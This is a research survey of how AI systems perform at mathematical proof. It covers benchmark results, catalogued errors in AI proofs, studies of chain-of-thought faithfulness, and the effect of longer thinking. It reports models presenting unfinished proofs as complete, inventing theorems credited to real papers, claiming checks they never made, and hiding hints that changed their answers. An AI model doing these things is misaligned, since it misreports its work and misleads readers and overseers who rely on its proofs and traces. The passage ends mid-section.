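Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 80% or more of the questions in every edition, but Siege, which used the same model, solved only three of First Proof's ten problems and left out five. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered 46% to 65%, while its predecessor Kimi K3 produced no correct proofs in Humanize. The tests use different problems, but the gaps show that a model can score well on research questions without reliably writing correct research proofs.

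Rankings also change with the kind of output. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol led on ArXivMath, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5. On MathArena's benchmark of formal proofs in Lean, the order of these three was reversed. Rankings on different answer-only tests agree more closely. Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions written by experts.

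An answer-only test also gives credit for lucky guesses. In the question about the unit ball, the area must lie between 0 and 4π, the area of the whole sphere, and a model could guess either extreme without an argument. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are possible. They also found that GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong August answers as guesses, so a user could have distinguished them from the answers it presented as derived.

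### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested models on conjectures that appeared to be open, whereas First Proof's contributors knew that their problems had solutions. The team collected conjectures from papers posted since February 2026, used language models to filter out those already resolved, and drew 200 at random, each from a different paper.

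GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures first. It could return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". The unresolved conjectures went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, along with the first attempt at each, and any still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The three models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples and left 75 conjectures unresolved. A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution then reviewed it, and 84% of the solutions passed.

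The models claimed to resolve 62.5% of the conjectures, but no expert checked the mathematics, so the study does not show how many of those claims are correct. A model may also miss errors that another copy of it has made. The First Proof results are a reason for caution, since half of the proofs that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted in June failed expert review.

Some of the solutions may be correct without being useful. A model classified about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds as objects that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. They included a cycle of five vertices and the trivial group, which has only one element. In such cases, the conjecture's authors may have forgotten to exclude an obvious exception. Some responses included the caveat that they refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", followed by a suggested amendment. The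 counterexamples from the third round were typically less routine. Jenne and colleagues did not set out to compare models, and their design does not allow it, because each later model received only the conjectures on which the earlier ones had failed.

### Announced successes and missing failures

Most reports of AI solving open problems do not come from a random sample or a fixed test. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that much of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how close the problem was to published work. Tao cited First Proof's June test as an example of evidence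 gathered under controlled conditions.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom summarize the first of these complaints by calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A company that announces ten correct proofs may have tried 12 problems or 10,000. Their benchmark fixes the denominator in advance at 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom selected for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. The scores are low partly because every solution had to be a formal proof in Lean, which is a demanding format.

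When OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October, it also disclosed how many problems its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or roughly 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those tried. Within days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics, but further checking could find more errors. The figures also don't show how many of the failed attempts ended with the model claiming a false proof.

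## How invalid steps enter a fluent proof

First Proof's editors published a summary of the referees' reports on each of the 39 solutions from June, so readers can see where the failed proofs went wrong. A false sentence does not always invalidate a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's solution in computability theory included a misleading, perhaps plainly false, outline of its strategy. One referee still rated the solution essentially flawless, because no step relied on the outline.

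*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, separates recoverable errors from fatal ones. A minor correction or an added justification can repair a recoverable error without changing the strategy, while a fatal error keeps the proof from establishing its conclusion. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes a similar distinction between gaps. It instructs model judges to ignore an omission that a competent grader could fill "without a new idea", and to report a gap as load-bearing if filling it would take something like a new lemma, a missing case or a nontrivial inequality.

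The table lists eight fatal errors from the June batch by what went wrong. The editors rejected all eight solutions.

| What went wrong | Field | System |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem invented and credited to a real paper | Metric geometry | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| An invented definition | Von Neumann algebras | Momus |
| A cited result that amounts to an open conjecture | Discrete probability | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
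| A lemma with a counterexample | Discrete probability | UCLA Moonshot Harness |
| "Almost everywhere" turned into "everywhere" | Random differential equations | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| Inequalities that fail under scaling | Metric geometry | Momus |
| A weaker theorem proved in place of the one asked | Metric geometry | UCLA Moonshot Harness |
| "Standard arguments" offered for the hardest step | Matroid theory | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |

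### Invented theorems and definitions

Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry concerns maps from one four-dimensional rectangle, R, to another, S. The maps send boundary to boundary, cover S once when overlaps count with a sign, and never increase the area of a surface. The task is to prove that if the shortest side of R is small enough compared with that of S, R must still be large in one of two specified ways.

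ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to this result, credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and easily deduced the answer from it. The paper is real, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that it contains no such statement. All three referees noticed that the proof assumes what it was supposed to prove. A reader who checked only the inferences would have found nothing wrong, because the deduction is valid.

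Momus was asked to prove that certain von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, have a property called proper proximality. It made up a definition of the term and cited a paper that came out before anyone had defined the property for algebras of this generality. Even a perfect argument from that definition would have established a different property.

The problem in discrete probability involves tossing several coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. Three equal weights rule out p = 0.4, because the heads then weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, which happens 35.2% of the time.

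The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using partial progress on an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of real numbers. They thought the inequality might hold up to p = 1/3, but suspected that proving this could be as hard as settling the whole conjecture.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed the full range up to 1/3. Its argument relied on two lemmas that did not appear in the sources it cited. The referees observed that a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would give a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open and probably at least as hard as the original problem. The rest of the argument was straightforward and appeared correct, because all the difficulty was in the cited lemmas. The model claimed to have proved much more than the contributors had, which was itself a reason to check those lemmas closely.

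### False lemmas and overextended theorems

The UCLA harness, which used the same underlying model, tried to cover the same range with a similar pair of lemmas, and it also attributed them to sources that do not seem to contain them. This time the referees constructed a counterexample to the main lemma, so a better citation could not have fixed the proof. The harness correctly ruled out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and it proved the inequality for those two values, but its argument for p up to 1/3 depended on the false lemma.

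A model can also cite a real theorem in a stronger form than the actual result. One problem asked whether a heat equation with random noise and an irregular extra force has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete. It correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which is the easier part, then cited a theorem to show that there is only one.

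The theorem guarantees that the average of the system's future distributions from a given starting point is absolutely continuous with respect to the invariant measure, so any set with probability zero under the invariant measure also has probability zero under the average. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the theorem as holding for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every starting point, which leaves out a set of probability zero.

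A system with two states, A and B, shows why the difference matters. Suppose the system always stays in the state where it starts. The distribution that puts all its probability on A is invariant and gives B probability zero, so "almost every starting point" means just A, and the guarantee holds there. The distribution that puts all its probability on B is also invariant. The true theorem allows a second invariant measure on the excluded set, but the overstated version would rule it out.

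Continuity from every starting point is labeled the "key point" in the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. The same model's solution to the Möbius band problem contains a superficially similar mistake, a citation for a smooth construction to a source whose construction is less smooth. The referees passed that proof with minor revisions because a correct reference was easy to supply.

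Models also apply theorems too broadly in simpler mathematics. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) looked for the first error in models' geometry reasoning. The most common first errors were inventing relations, such as assuming from a diagram that two lines are parallel, and applying theorems before establishing that their conditions held. Arithmetic slips were less common.

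### A scaling test for inequalities

Momus's solution to Guth's problem contained two false inequalities on its first page. One referee refuted both by enlarging the two rectangles together. Readers can often apply this test without following the rest of a proof.

Suppose a map f from R to S meets the problem's conditions. If we multiply every length in both rectangles by a positive number c and replace f(x) with c·f(x/c), the new map covers the scaled S once and still never increases an area, because the domain and the image are scaled by the same factor. Any inequality that follows from the conditions must therefore hold for every positive c.

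In Momus's inequalities, the left side grew as c⁴ and the right side as c⁵. Doubling every length would multiply the left side by 16 and the right side by 32. If the two sides start at positive values A and B, there are two possibilities:

- If the claim is that Ac⁴ ≥ Bc⁵, then A ≥ Bc, which fails once c is greater than A/B.
- If the claim is that Ac⁴ ≤ Bc⁵, then A ≤ Bc, which fails once c is less than A/B.

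Guth's own inequalities pass the test. One of the two alternatives in his result is

R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k·S₁·S₂^(1/2)·S₃^(3/2)·S₄

where the subscripts number the sides from shortest to longest and k is a constant. The left side multiplies four lengths, and the exponents on the right add up to 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so both sides grow as c⁴. The other alternative, R₃R₄ > k·S₃S₄, has c² on both sides.

The same test refutes the claim that a + b ≥ 2ab for all positive a and b. Multiplying a and b by c multiplies the left side by c and the right by c², and at a = b = 2 the inequality would require 4 ≥ 8. An inequality can pass the test and still be false. Both sides of a + b ≥ 3√(ab) scale equally, but it fails at a = b = 1. The test also works only if the variables still meet the inequality's conditions after scaling. The inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2 is true for positive x but looks unbalanced because the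 1 in the numerator is a fixed number. Replacing that 1 with a² gives x + a²/x ≥ 2a for positive a, which balances when x and a are scaled together.

### The wrong theorem and the missing step

On Guth's problem, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. This is like being asked to prove that x + 1/x is at least 2 for positive x, and correctly proving that it is at least 1. The harness also developed an estimate that appears in Guth's solution, but never used it to prove anything.

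A reader who checks a proof line by line can miss that it is a valid proof of the wrong statement. To catch this, the reader has to compare what the proof establishes with the original question. *LeanPRM* (2026) sorts reasoning errors into ten classes, such as missing cases and misapplied theorems, but only its catch-all "other" could cover this failure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a category for it, "wrong conclusions", in which a model derives something other than the required result.

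Momus twice erred even earlier, by choosing the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. In the computability problem, it tried to prove that a certain structure doesn't exist, when it does. It added a hypothesis it didn't need and spent most of the solution verifying it.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem on matroids, structures that generalize linear independence, may be the most readable of the failed solutions. The question was whether a symmetry of one ordered collection extends to a larger one. The contributors, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, divided the work into recognizing that the answer is yes, constructing the extended map, and verifying that the map is well defined. They estimated in advance that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of managing the first two parts but only a 40–50% chance of managing the verification.

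The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's writing generally lucid. But it covered the easy material at length and dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments that were insufficient and to several important works in the field that were irrelevant.

ProofCouncil failed on the same problem by asserting that a fact it needed was in the literature. One of its citations proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after much thought they had only ideas for a proof, not a proof itself. ProofCouncil's argument was therefore missing an essential step, even if the fact is true.

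First Proof's announcement of the October results does not sort the incorrect solutions by type of error, so it is unclear which of these errors have become rarer since June. The citation faults that remained in October could be missing credit rather than invented theorems.

### Errors in AI proofs of Euclid

Euclid's *Elements* is a more controlled setting. Its 465 propositions build on a fixed list of postulates, definitions and general principles, so each step can cite an earlier result by number. These proofs fall between ordinary prose and formal proof.

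Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove every proposition. The models received the statement and a list of everything they were allowed to cite, but no human proof. A model judge then compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and put it in one of four categories:

- P (perfect match): the proof cites exactly the same results as Heath's;
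- G (granularity difference): it follows the same logical path in more or less detail;
- D (path difference): it reaches the conclusion by a different valid route;
- E (error): it has a logical defect.

The judge could assign E for a missing case, a citation of a later proposition, an unsupported assertion, a circular or empty citation, or a cited result that does not imply the claim. It gave borderline proofs the benefit of the doubt. A separate audit then looked for geometric contradictions in the D proofs, such as placing a point inside a triangle in one step and relying on its being outside in another. Each step can seem sound by itself, so finding the contradiction requires comparing them. This audit found 11 of the 29 proofs that the AI checks flagged as errors.

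| Run | P | G | D | E, according to AI | E, confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first | 22 | 317 | 115 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second | 18 | 320 | 119 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, third | 24 | 295 | 136 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 | 0 | No expert review |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 | 0 | No expert review |

Two experts from the team examined all 29 flagged proofs and confirmed errors in 26, or 1.9% of Opus 4.6's 1,395 proofs. The other three were false alarms on two propositions about square numbers. The judge had faulted the model for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proofs cover but the propositions don't mention.

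The errors were mostly not systematic. Opus 4.6 never failed the same proposition in all three runs, and it failed only four propositions twice. When given a summary of each mistake, it produced passing proofs for all 26 propositions it had gotten wrong. Errors were more common on harder material. Heath's proofs averaged 755 words for the propositions that Opus 4.6 got wrong, compared with 153 words for those where its citations matched his exactly.

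The zeros for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are encouraging, but they come from the AI checks alone. The judge accepted any P proof without further analysis, and the geometric audit covered only D proofs, which left 431 of Fable 5.1's 465 proofs unaudited. Apart from the flagged errors, the experts reviewed only 18 proofs, all D proofs by Opus 4.6. They found no errors, but with so small a sample, the error rate among such proofs could still be as high as about 15%.

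*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) used a formal method to check the steps of written proofs, and found faults in both AI-generated and human ones. It refuted an AI-generated proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, because the proof wrongly claimed that an angle was a right angle. In the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and their translations, it marked 33 missing assumptions, 17 other gaps and two citation mistakes. One edition cites the proposition on bisecting an angle for a step that bisects a line.

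### Careful routine steps beside a missing hard one

In the June reports, referees repeatedly complained that AI solutions treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. Abouzaid and colleagues give no count, but according to their summaries, all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed solutions had a citation at or near the decisive step that did not supply what the proof needed. Four of these are described above. The fifth, on von Neumann algebras, cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how to apply it. One referee wrote that the approach works but needs "a significant amount of additional arguments". This pattern is dangerous because readers can infer little about the decisive step from the quality of the rest of the text.

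The usual explanation is that a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece has to be plausible given what came before. In published papers, "by standard arguments" or a citation often replaces a long derivation. A model that reaches a point where a long derivation is needed can therefore write the same thing, even if no derivation exists. This explanation fits the cases well, but it is a conjecture, and First Proof's test was not designed to check it.

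Self-checking could produce the same pattern, though this too is conjecture. Models can usually find and fix errors in routine steps, so the remaining errors would be concentrated where the model can neither prove the step nor recognize that its attempt fails.

OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro may also have encouraged false citations. It called for "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements", and a false citation appears to meet that requirement. First Proof tested only one prompt with this model, so the results can't show how much the wording mattered.

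After a preliminary look at the unsolved problems, Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that in some cases the AI never found the key idea, while in others it had the right approach but could not complete the details (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news report on the June test). His account explains why a system might fail to finish a proof, but not why it would present the proof as finished.

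There is better evidence that the models attend to routine detail. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of the citations in Opus 4.6's proofs of Euclid were to definitions, postulates and general principles, compared with 13% in Heath's. The model tended to rebuild arguments from these foundations where Heath cited an established theorem, and its proofs averaged 568 words to his 314. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also relied more on foundations than Heath did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems had almost no effect.

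Li and colleagues suggest that this habit is partly why AI proofs are long and cover small details. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The habit cannot explain why a model skips the hardest step.

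## Whether the visible reasoning shows how the result was reached

A solution's validity is separate from its faithfulness, which is whether it shows how the model got its answer. The steps can be valid but unrelated to that process, or they can accurately describe the model's method even though the method proves nothing.

Suppose a model recalls that the minimum of x + 1/x is 2 because it has seen the problem many times. If it then writes out x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x as though it had used the algebra to find the answer, the proof is valid but the trace is unfaithful. Another model might actually get its answer by setting the two terms equal, and say so. Its trace would be faithful, but its argument would not prove that 2 is the minimum. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that seems to have described its own guess accurately. The model wrote "I will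 bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed an answer and checked it.

Researchers don't always distinguish whether a step is valid from whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its result. *C2-Faith* (2026) tells model judges to call a step "unfaithful" if it doesn't follow logically from the steps before it, but that defines invalidity. Reading a trace can reveal an invalid step, but it can't establish faithfulness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model reasoned that way or made up the explanation afterward.

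### Illogical shortcuts in Putnam solutions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched solutions to Putnam problems for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts". In these, a model reaches a correct answer through a clearly illogical step without acknowledging the fault, but calls the same step illogical when asked in a separate chat.

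The team chose 215 problems with answers that are hard to guess, and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. Language models split each solution into steps and picked out the ones that led to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these steps, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution later took it back. The team manually reviewed every flagged solution.

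One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which failed. It then said that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. A real proof can rule out n = 2 by considering remainders on division by 3. For larger n, it can show that a, b and c must all be even and could be halved forever, which is impossible for positive integers.

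The table shows the share of correct solutions that contained at least one confirmed shortcut.

| Models | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.84% | 4.39% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.70% | 1.16% |
| Qwen 72B and QwQ 32B Preview | 8.70% | 2.44% |

The thinking model did better in each pair, but only the Claude comparison has consistent figures and more than a few cases. DeepSeek's percentages represent three solutions for one model and two for the other. The Qwen percentages conflict with the paper's counts of 10 shortcuts among Qwen 72B's 41 correct solutions and one among QwQ's 115. Those counts give 24% and 0.9%, so the published rates seem to swap the two totals. The abstract's rates of up to 13% come from a separate test with pairs of opposite factual questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of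 A.

Models could have reached right answers through bad arguments because they had memorized the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore tested ten problems from the December 2024 Putnam, held after the models' training cutoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 17 of its own correct solutions as containing shortcuts, and manual review confirmed 14. The team also generated 26 new solutions to problems where the model had previously taken a shortcut, and 17 contained one again. Only five of those 17 reached the right answer, so counting shortcuts only in correct solutions misses many of them.

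In separate chats, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps clearly illogical, compared with 88 of its other 1,240 steps. It could evidently identify most of its bad steps, while the weaker models identified few of theirs.

This doesn't prove that the answers came from somewhere else. A model may jump to a conclusion exactly as written and identify the mistake only when a question points to it. The trace is then a faithful record of bad reasoning. A claim to have done work that appears nowhere is better evidence of unfaithfulness. When Claude wrote that it had done a "careful examination" without extended thinking, there was no hidden text where it could have done one.

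### Similar tests on newer models

Those six models are now long out of date, but newer ones also write steps that they can recognize as invalid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* collected proofs containing an invalid inference from the nine best models it tested. It picked one such inference from each proof and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The models correctly answered no every time. They therefore had the logical knowledge to avoid these errors, but the test doesn't show that they had reached their conclusions by another route.

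*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to expert-level physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Physicists and language models labeled the errors, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24. The team recorded the first false claim whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of these solutions may still contain a sound argument.

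Ren and colleagues looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching, generalizing from a few cases or checking a candidate without ruling out others. Frontier models used such shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of their correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry. GPT-5.5 used them in 21% and Kimi K3 in 11%. These rates are rough because the automatic judge agreed with experts on only about 75% of solutions, both missing shortcuts and flagging solutions that had none.

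Some of these shortcuts are also valid proofs. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the size of the primes from the number's sixth root and tested nearby candidates until the product matched. Because a whole number has only one factorization into primes, the match proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. The model also described how it found the answer in its trace.

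### Planted hints

Researchers can test faithfulness directly by introducing an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. It considers only the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and the score is the share of these in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. For example, the hint might be that a textbook gives the minimum of x + 4/x² as 3.17. If the model then answers 3.17 and its trace contains only a derivation, the trace has left out the hint that changed the answer.

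*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted the score better than model size did. It also cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Different models and hints could account for much of the gap between the two studies.

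When researchers know that a hint changed the answer, failing to mention it is good evidence that the trace is unfaithful, but a trace that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. Hint tests are also awkward to apply to proofs, because the problem often states the result to be proved. Researchers would have to plant something else, such as a false lemma or a misleading suggestion about the method.

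### Altered steps

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In the argument about x + 1/x, they might replace "x = 1" with "x = 2". The model could then:

- ignore the change and still answer 2;
- point out that 2 does not equal 1/2, and correct the step;
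- accept the change and answer 2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the type of alteration. In the grade-school problems, the model usually seemed to ignore altered steps, but the share a model judge classified as ignored rather than corrected depended heavily on the judge's instructions.

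If altering a written step changes the answer, the model used that step when it continued. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and recalculated without showing it. A mathematician should also correct a wrong line, so resistance to altered steps can be a sign of good reasoning. Jia and Mu also caution that their test doesn't show whether the original trace reflected the model's internal computation.

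Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text with changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They gave Qwen3-4B, another small open model, chains of two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. Editing the written result of one lookup changed the final answer to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and swapped in activations from a run with a different intermediate result, the figure was 76.9%. The text edit may have more effect because the model can reread the altered words, so they advise treating scores from text editing as upper bounds. They tested only artificial lookup tasks, and the size of the gap may be different in mathematics.

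None of these tests is enough on its own, because a trace can be unfaithful in several ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements: the trace must contain the information behind the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the answer must depend on it. A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. For instance, a model may rely on every written step but omit the hint that led it to choose those steps.

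### Hidden traces and published summaries

Researchers can also compare a trace with the finished solution to find doubts, failed attempts or guesses that the solution leaves out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that 9 of 18 hidden Claude Opus 4.8 traces on 2025 AIME problems stated the answer before deriving it. The model may have remembered the answer or worked it out without writing down the steps, and the text alone can't show which.

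Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for the leading commercial models because Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI also presents protecting exact traces as a safety measure.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They didn't measure how often this happens, but a reader would need these details to judge how confident the model was.

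OpenAI's mathematical releases in 2026 included only accounts of this kind. In August it published solutions to ten open problems, along with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished traces, as Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. For ten of the 372 problems in its October release, OpenAI provided what *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls "summaries of the model's reasoning". The average result had taken computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI labeled the summaries "reasoning traces" elsewhere in the release.

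Tests that alter a reasoning step require access to the raw trace and control over how the model continues, so outsiders mostly run them on open models. As a result, there is little public evidence about the faithfulness of reasoning from the commercial models that did best on First Proof.

### When the trace matters

A proof is valid if every step holds, whether the model found it by careful deduction, by recall or by luck. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, and a missing reasoning trace doesn't make those proofs any less valid.

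The trace is useful when a proof fails or a reader can't check all of it. The trace might show whether the model lacked the key idea or only the details, and so whether the approach is worth another attempt. In 2025, OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 raw traces of o3-mini-high's work on FrontierMath problems. Fourteen mathematicians analyzed them for Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* to learn how the model solved problems and where it fell short.

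Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are often more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. If a trace shows that the model guessed a lemma, the reader should check it even if the model states it confidently in the finished proof. But a trace without visible doubts is weak evidence that the lemma is true, because traces can omit what influenced the model and describe checks it never made.

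Traces could also help settle questions of credit. The finished Möbius band proofs don't show where their use of Richard Schwartz's terminology came from, but a full record of a model's searches and reasoning might.

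## Whether longer thinking and repeated attempts make proofs more correct

A chain of thought can help a model write a valid proof whether or not it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. Developers can use more computation on a problem by letting the model think longer, having it make several attempts, selecting the best attempt, or having it check and revise its work. All of these can help a system find a valid proof, but only some help it recognize an invalid one, which matters more to a reader who can't check the proof.

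### Errors in a long chain of thought

A 100-step proof is invalid if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the proof is valid with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model finds and repairs 90% of its errors, the error rate per step drops to 0.1% and the proof is valid about 90% of the time. A longer chain of thought gives the model room to make these repairs without making the finished proof longer.

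Rechecking can also introduce errors. If the model repairs 90% of its errors but breaks one in every 200 correct steps, the 100-step proof is valid only about 55% of the time. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across steps, but many failed proofs in First Proof's June batch handled the routine steps carefully and went wrong at the hardest one. Rechecking the routine steps doesn't fix such a proof if the model can't prove the hardest step.

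The cleanest test would be to run one model on the same proof problems at several effort levels and have experts grade the proofs without knowing the effort level. MathArena's rankings can't replace this test, because Dekoninck and colleagues run each model with its developer's recommended settings. Comparisons between models are poor evidence about the effect of length. In a March 2026 test in which models were given false statements to prove, Step 3.5 Flash wrote about 86,000 tokens per response and scored 7%, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 34,000 and scored 37%.

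Comparing one model's long and short responses is also misleading, because harder problems take more text. In *Magenta* (2026), a small model, K2-Horizon-7B, revises its arguments with feedback from Lean. It solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO and used the most tokens on Problems 3 and 6, which were among the hardest.

The MathArena team found better evidence while investigating odd results. Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Google's own figures and sometimes failed fairly easy problems. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made the model stop thinking too early, and its performance improved significantly once the team removed the phrase. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often ran into its limit of 128,000 tokens on a set of hard final-answer questions. The team could not raise the limit, but after they turned on a deprecated setting, the model did much better and rarely reached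 it.

Training can also make long chains of thought less necessary. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers to research questions. The small model's score on ArXivMath rose by 2.8 percentage points, and its chains of thought became much shorter.

The best evidence that a single long attempt helps comes from formal proofs. *h1* (2026) runs a model in a simple loop on one Lean proof, and the model periodically condenses its work so that it can continue. Successful attempts took up to 1,123 of these rounds, 95 hours or 7,124 lines of proof. Models solved more problems as the budget rose. Extending one attempt could be more efficient than starting again, even on open research problems. The simple loop often did as well as more elaborate harnesses that used the same model at a similar cost.

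These are gains in finding proofs. Lean rejects invalid attempts, so a model that keeps trying either finds a valid proof or finds none. Natural-language proofs have no such automatic check, so a model that works on one for 95 hours may stop at an argument that looks complete but isn't.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a proof has a 0.3 probability of success, the pass@k formula gives an 83% chance that at least one of five independent attempts is valid, and a more than 99% chance with 16 attempts.

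This formula doesn't work with a benchmark average when success rates vary between problems. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average is 30%, but five attempts at each problem solve only about 49% of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. Repeated attempts help most when a model can solve a problem but does so unreliably, as was the case for the moderately difficult competition problems that Epoch AI examined in 2025.

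A system can also divide its budget between new attempts and revisions of old ones. *OProver* (2026) studied this trade-off for Lean proofs. The total budget is the number of revision rounds multiplied by the number of samples per round. With a budget of 32, a system could make 32 separate attempts or work on four proofs for eight rounds each. More rounds let the model use Lean's feedback to repair a proof, and more samples give it more chances to start from a better idea.

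The success rate rose with the budget, but each doubling added less than the one before. On two benchmarks where the models already did well, the success rate soon leveled off. It rose more steadily on PutnamBench, where it started much lower.

### Choosing one proof

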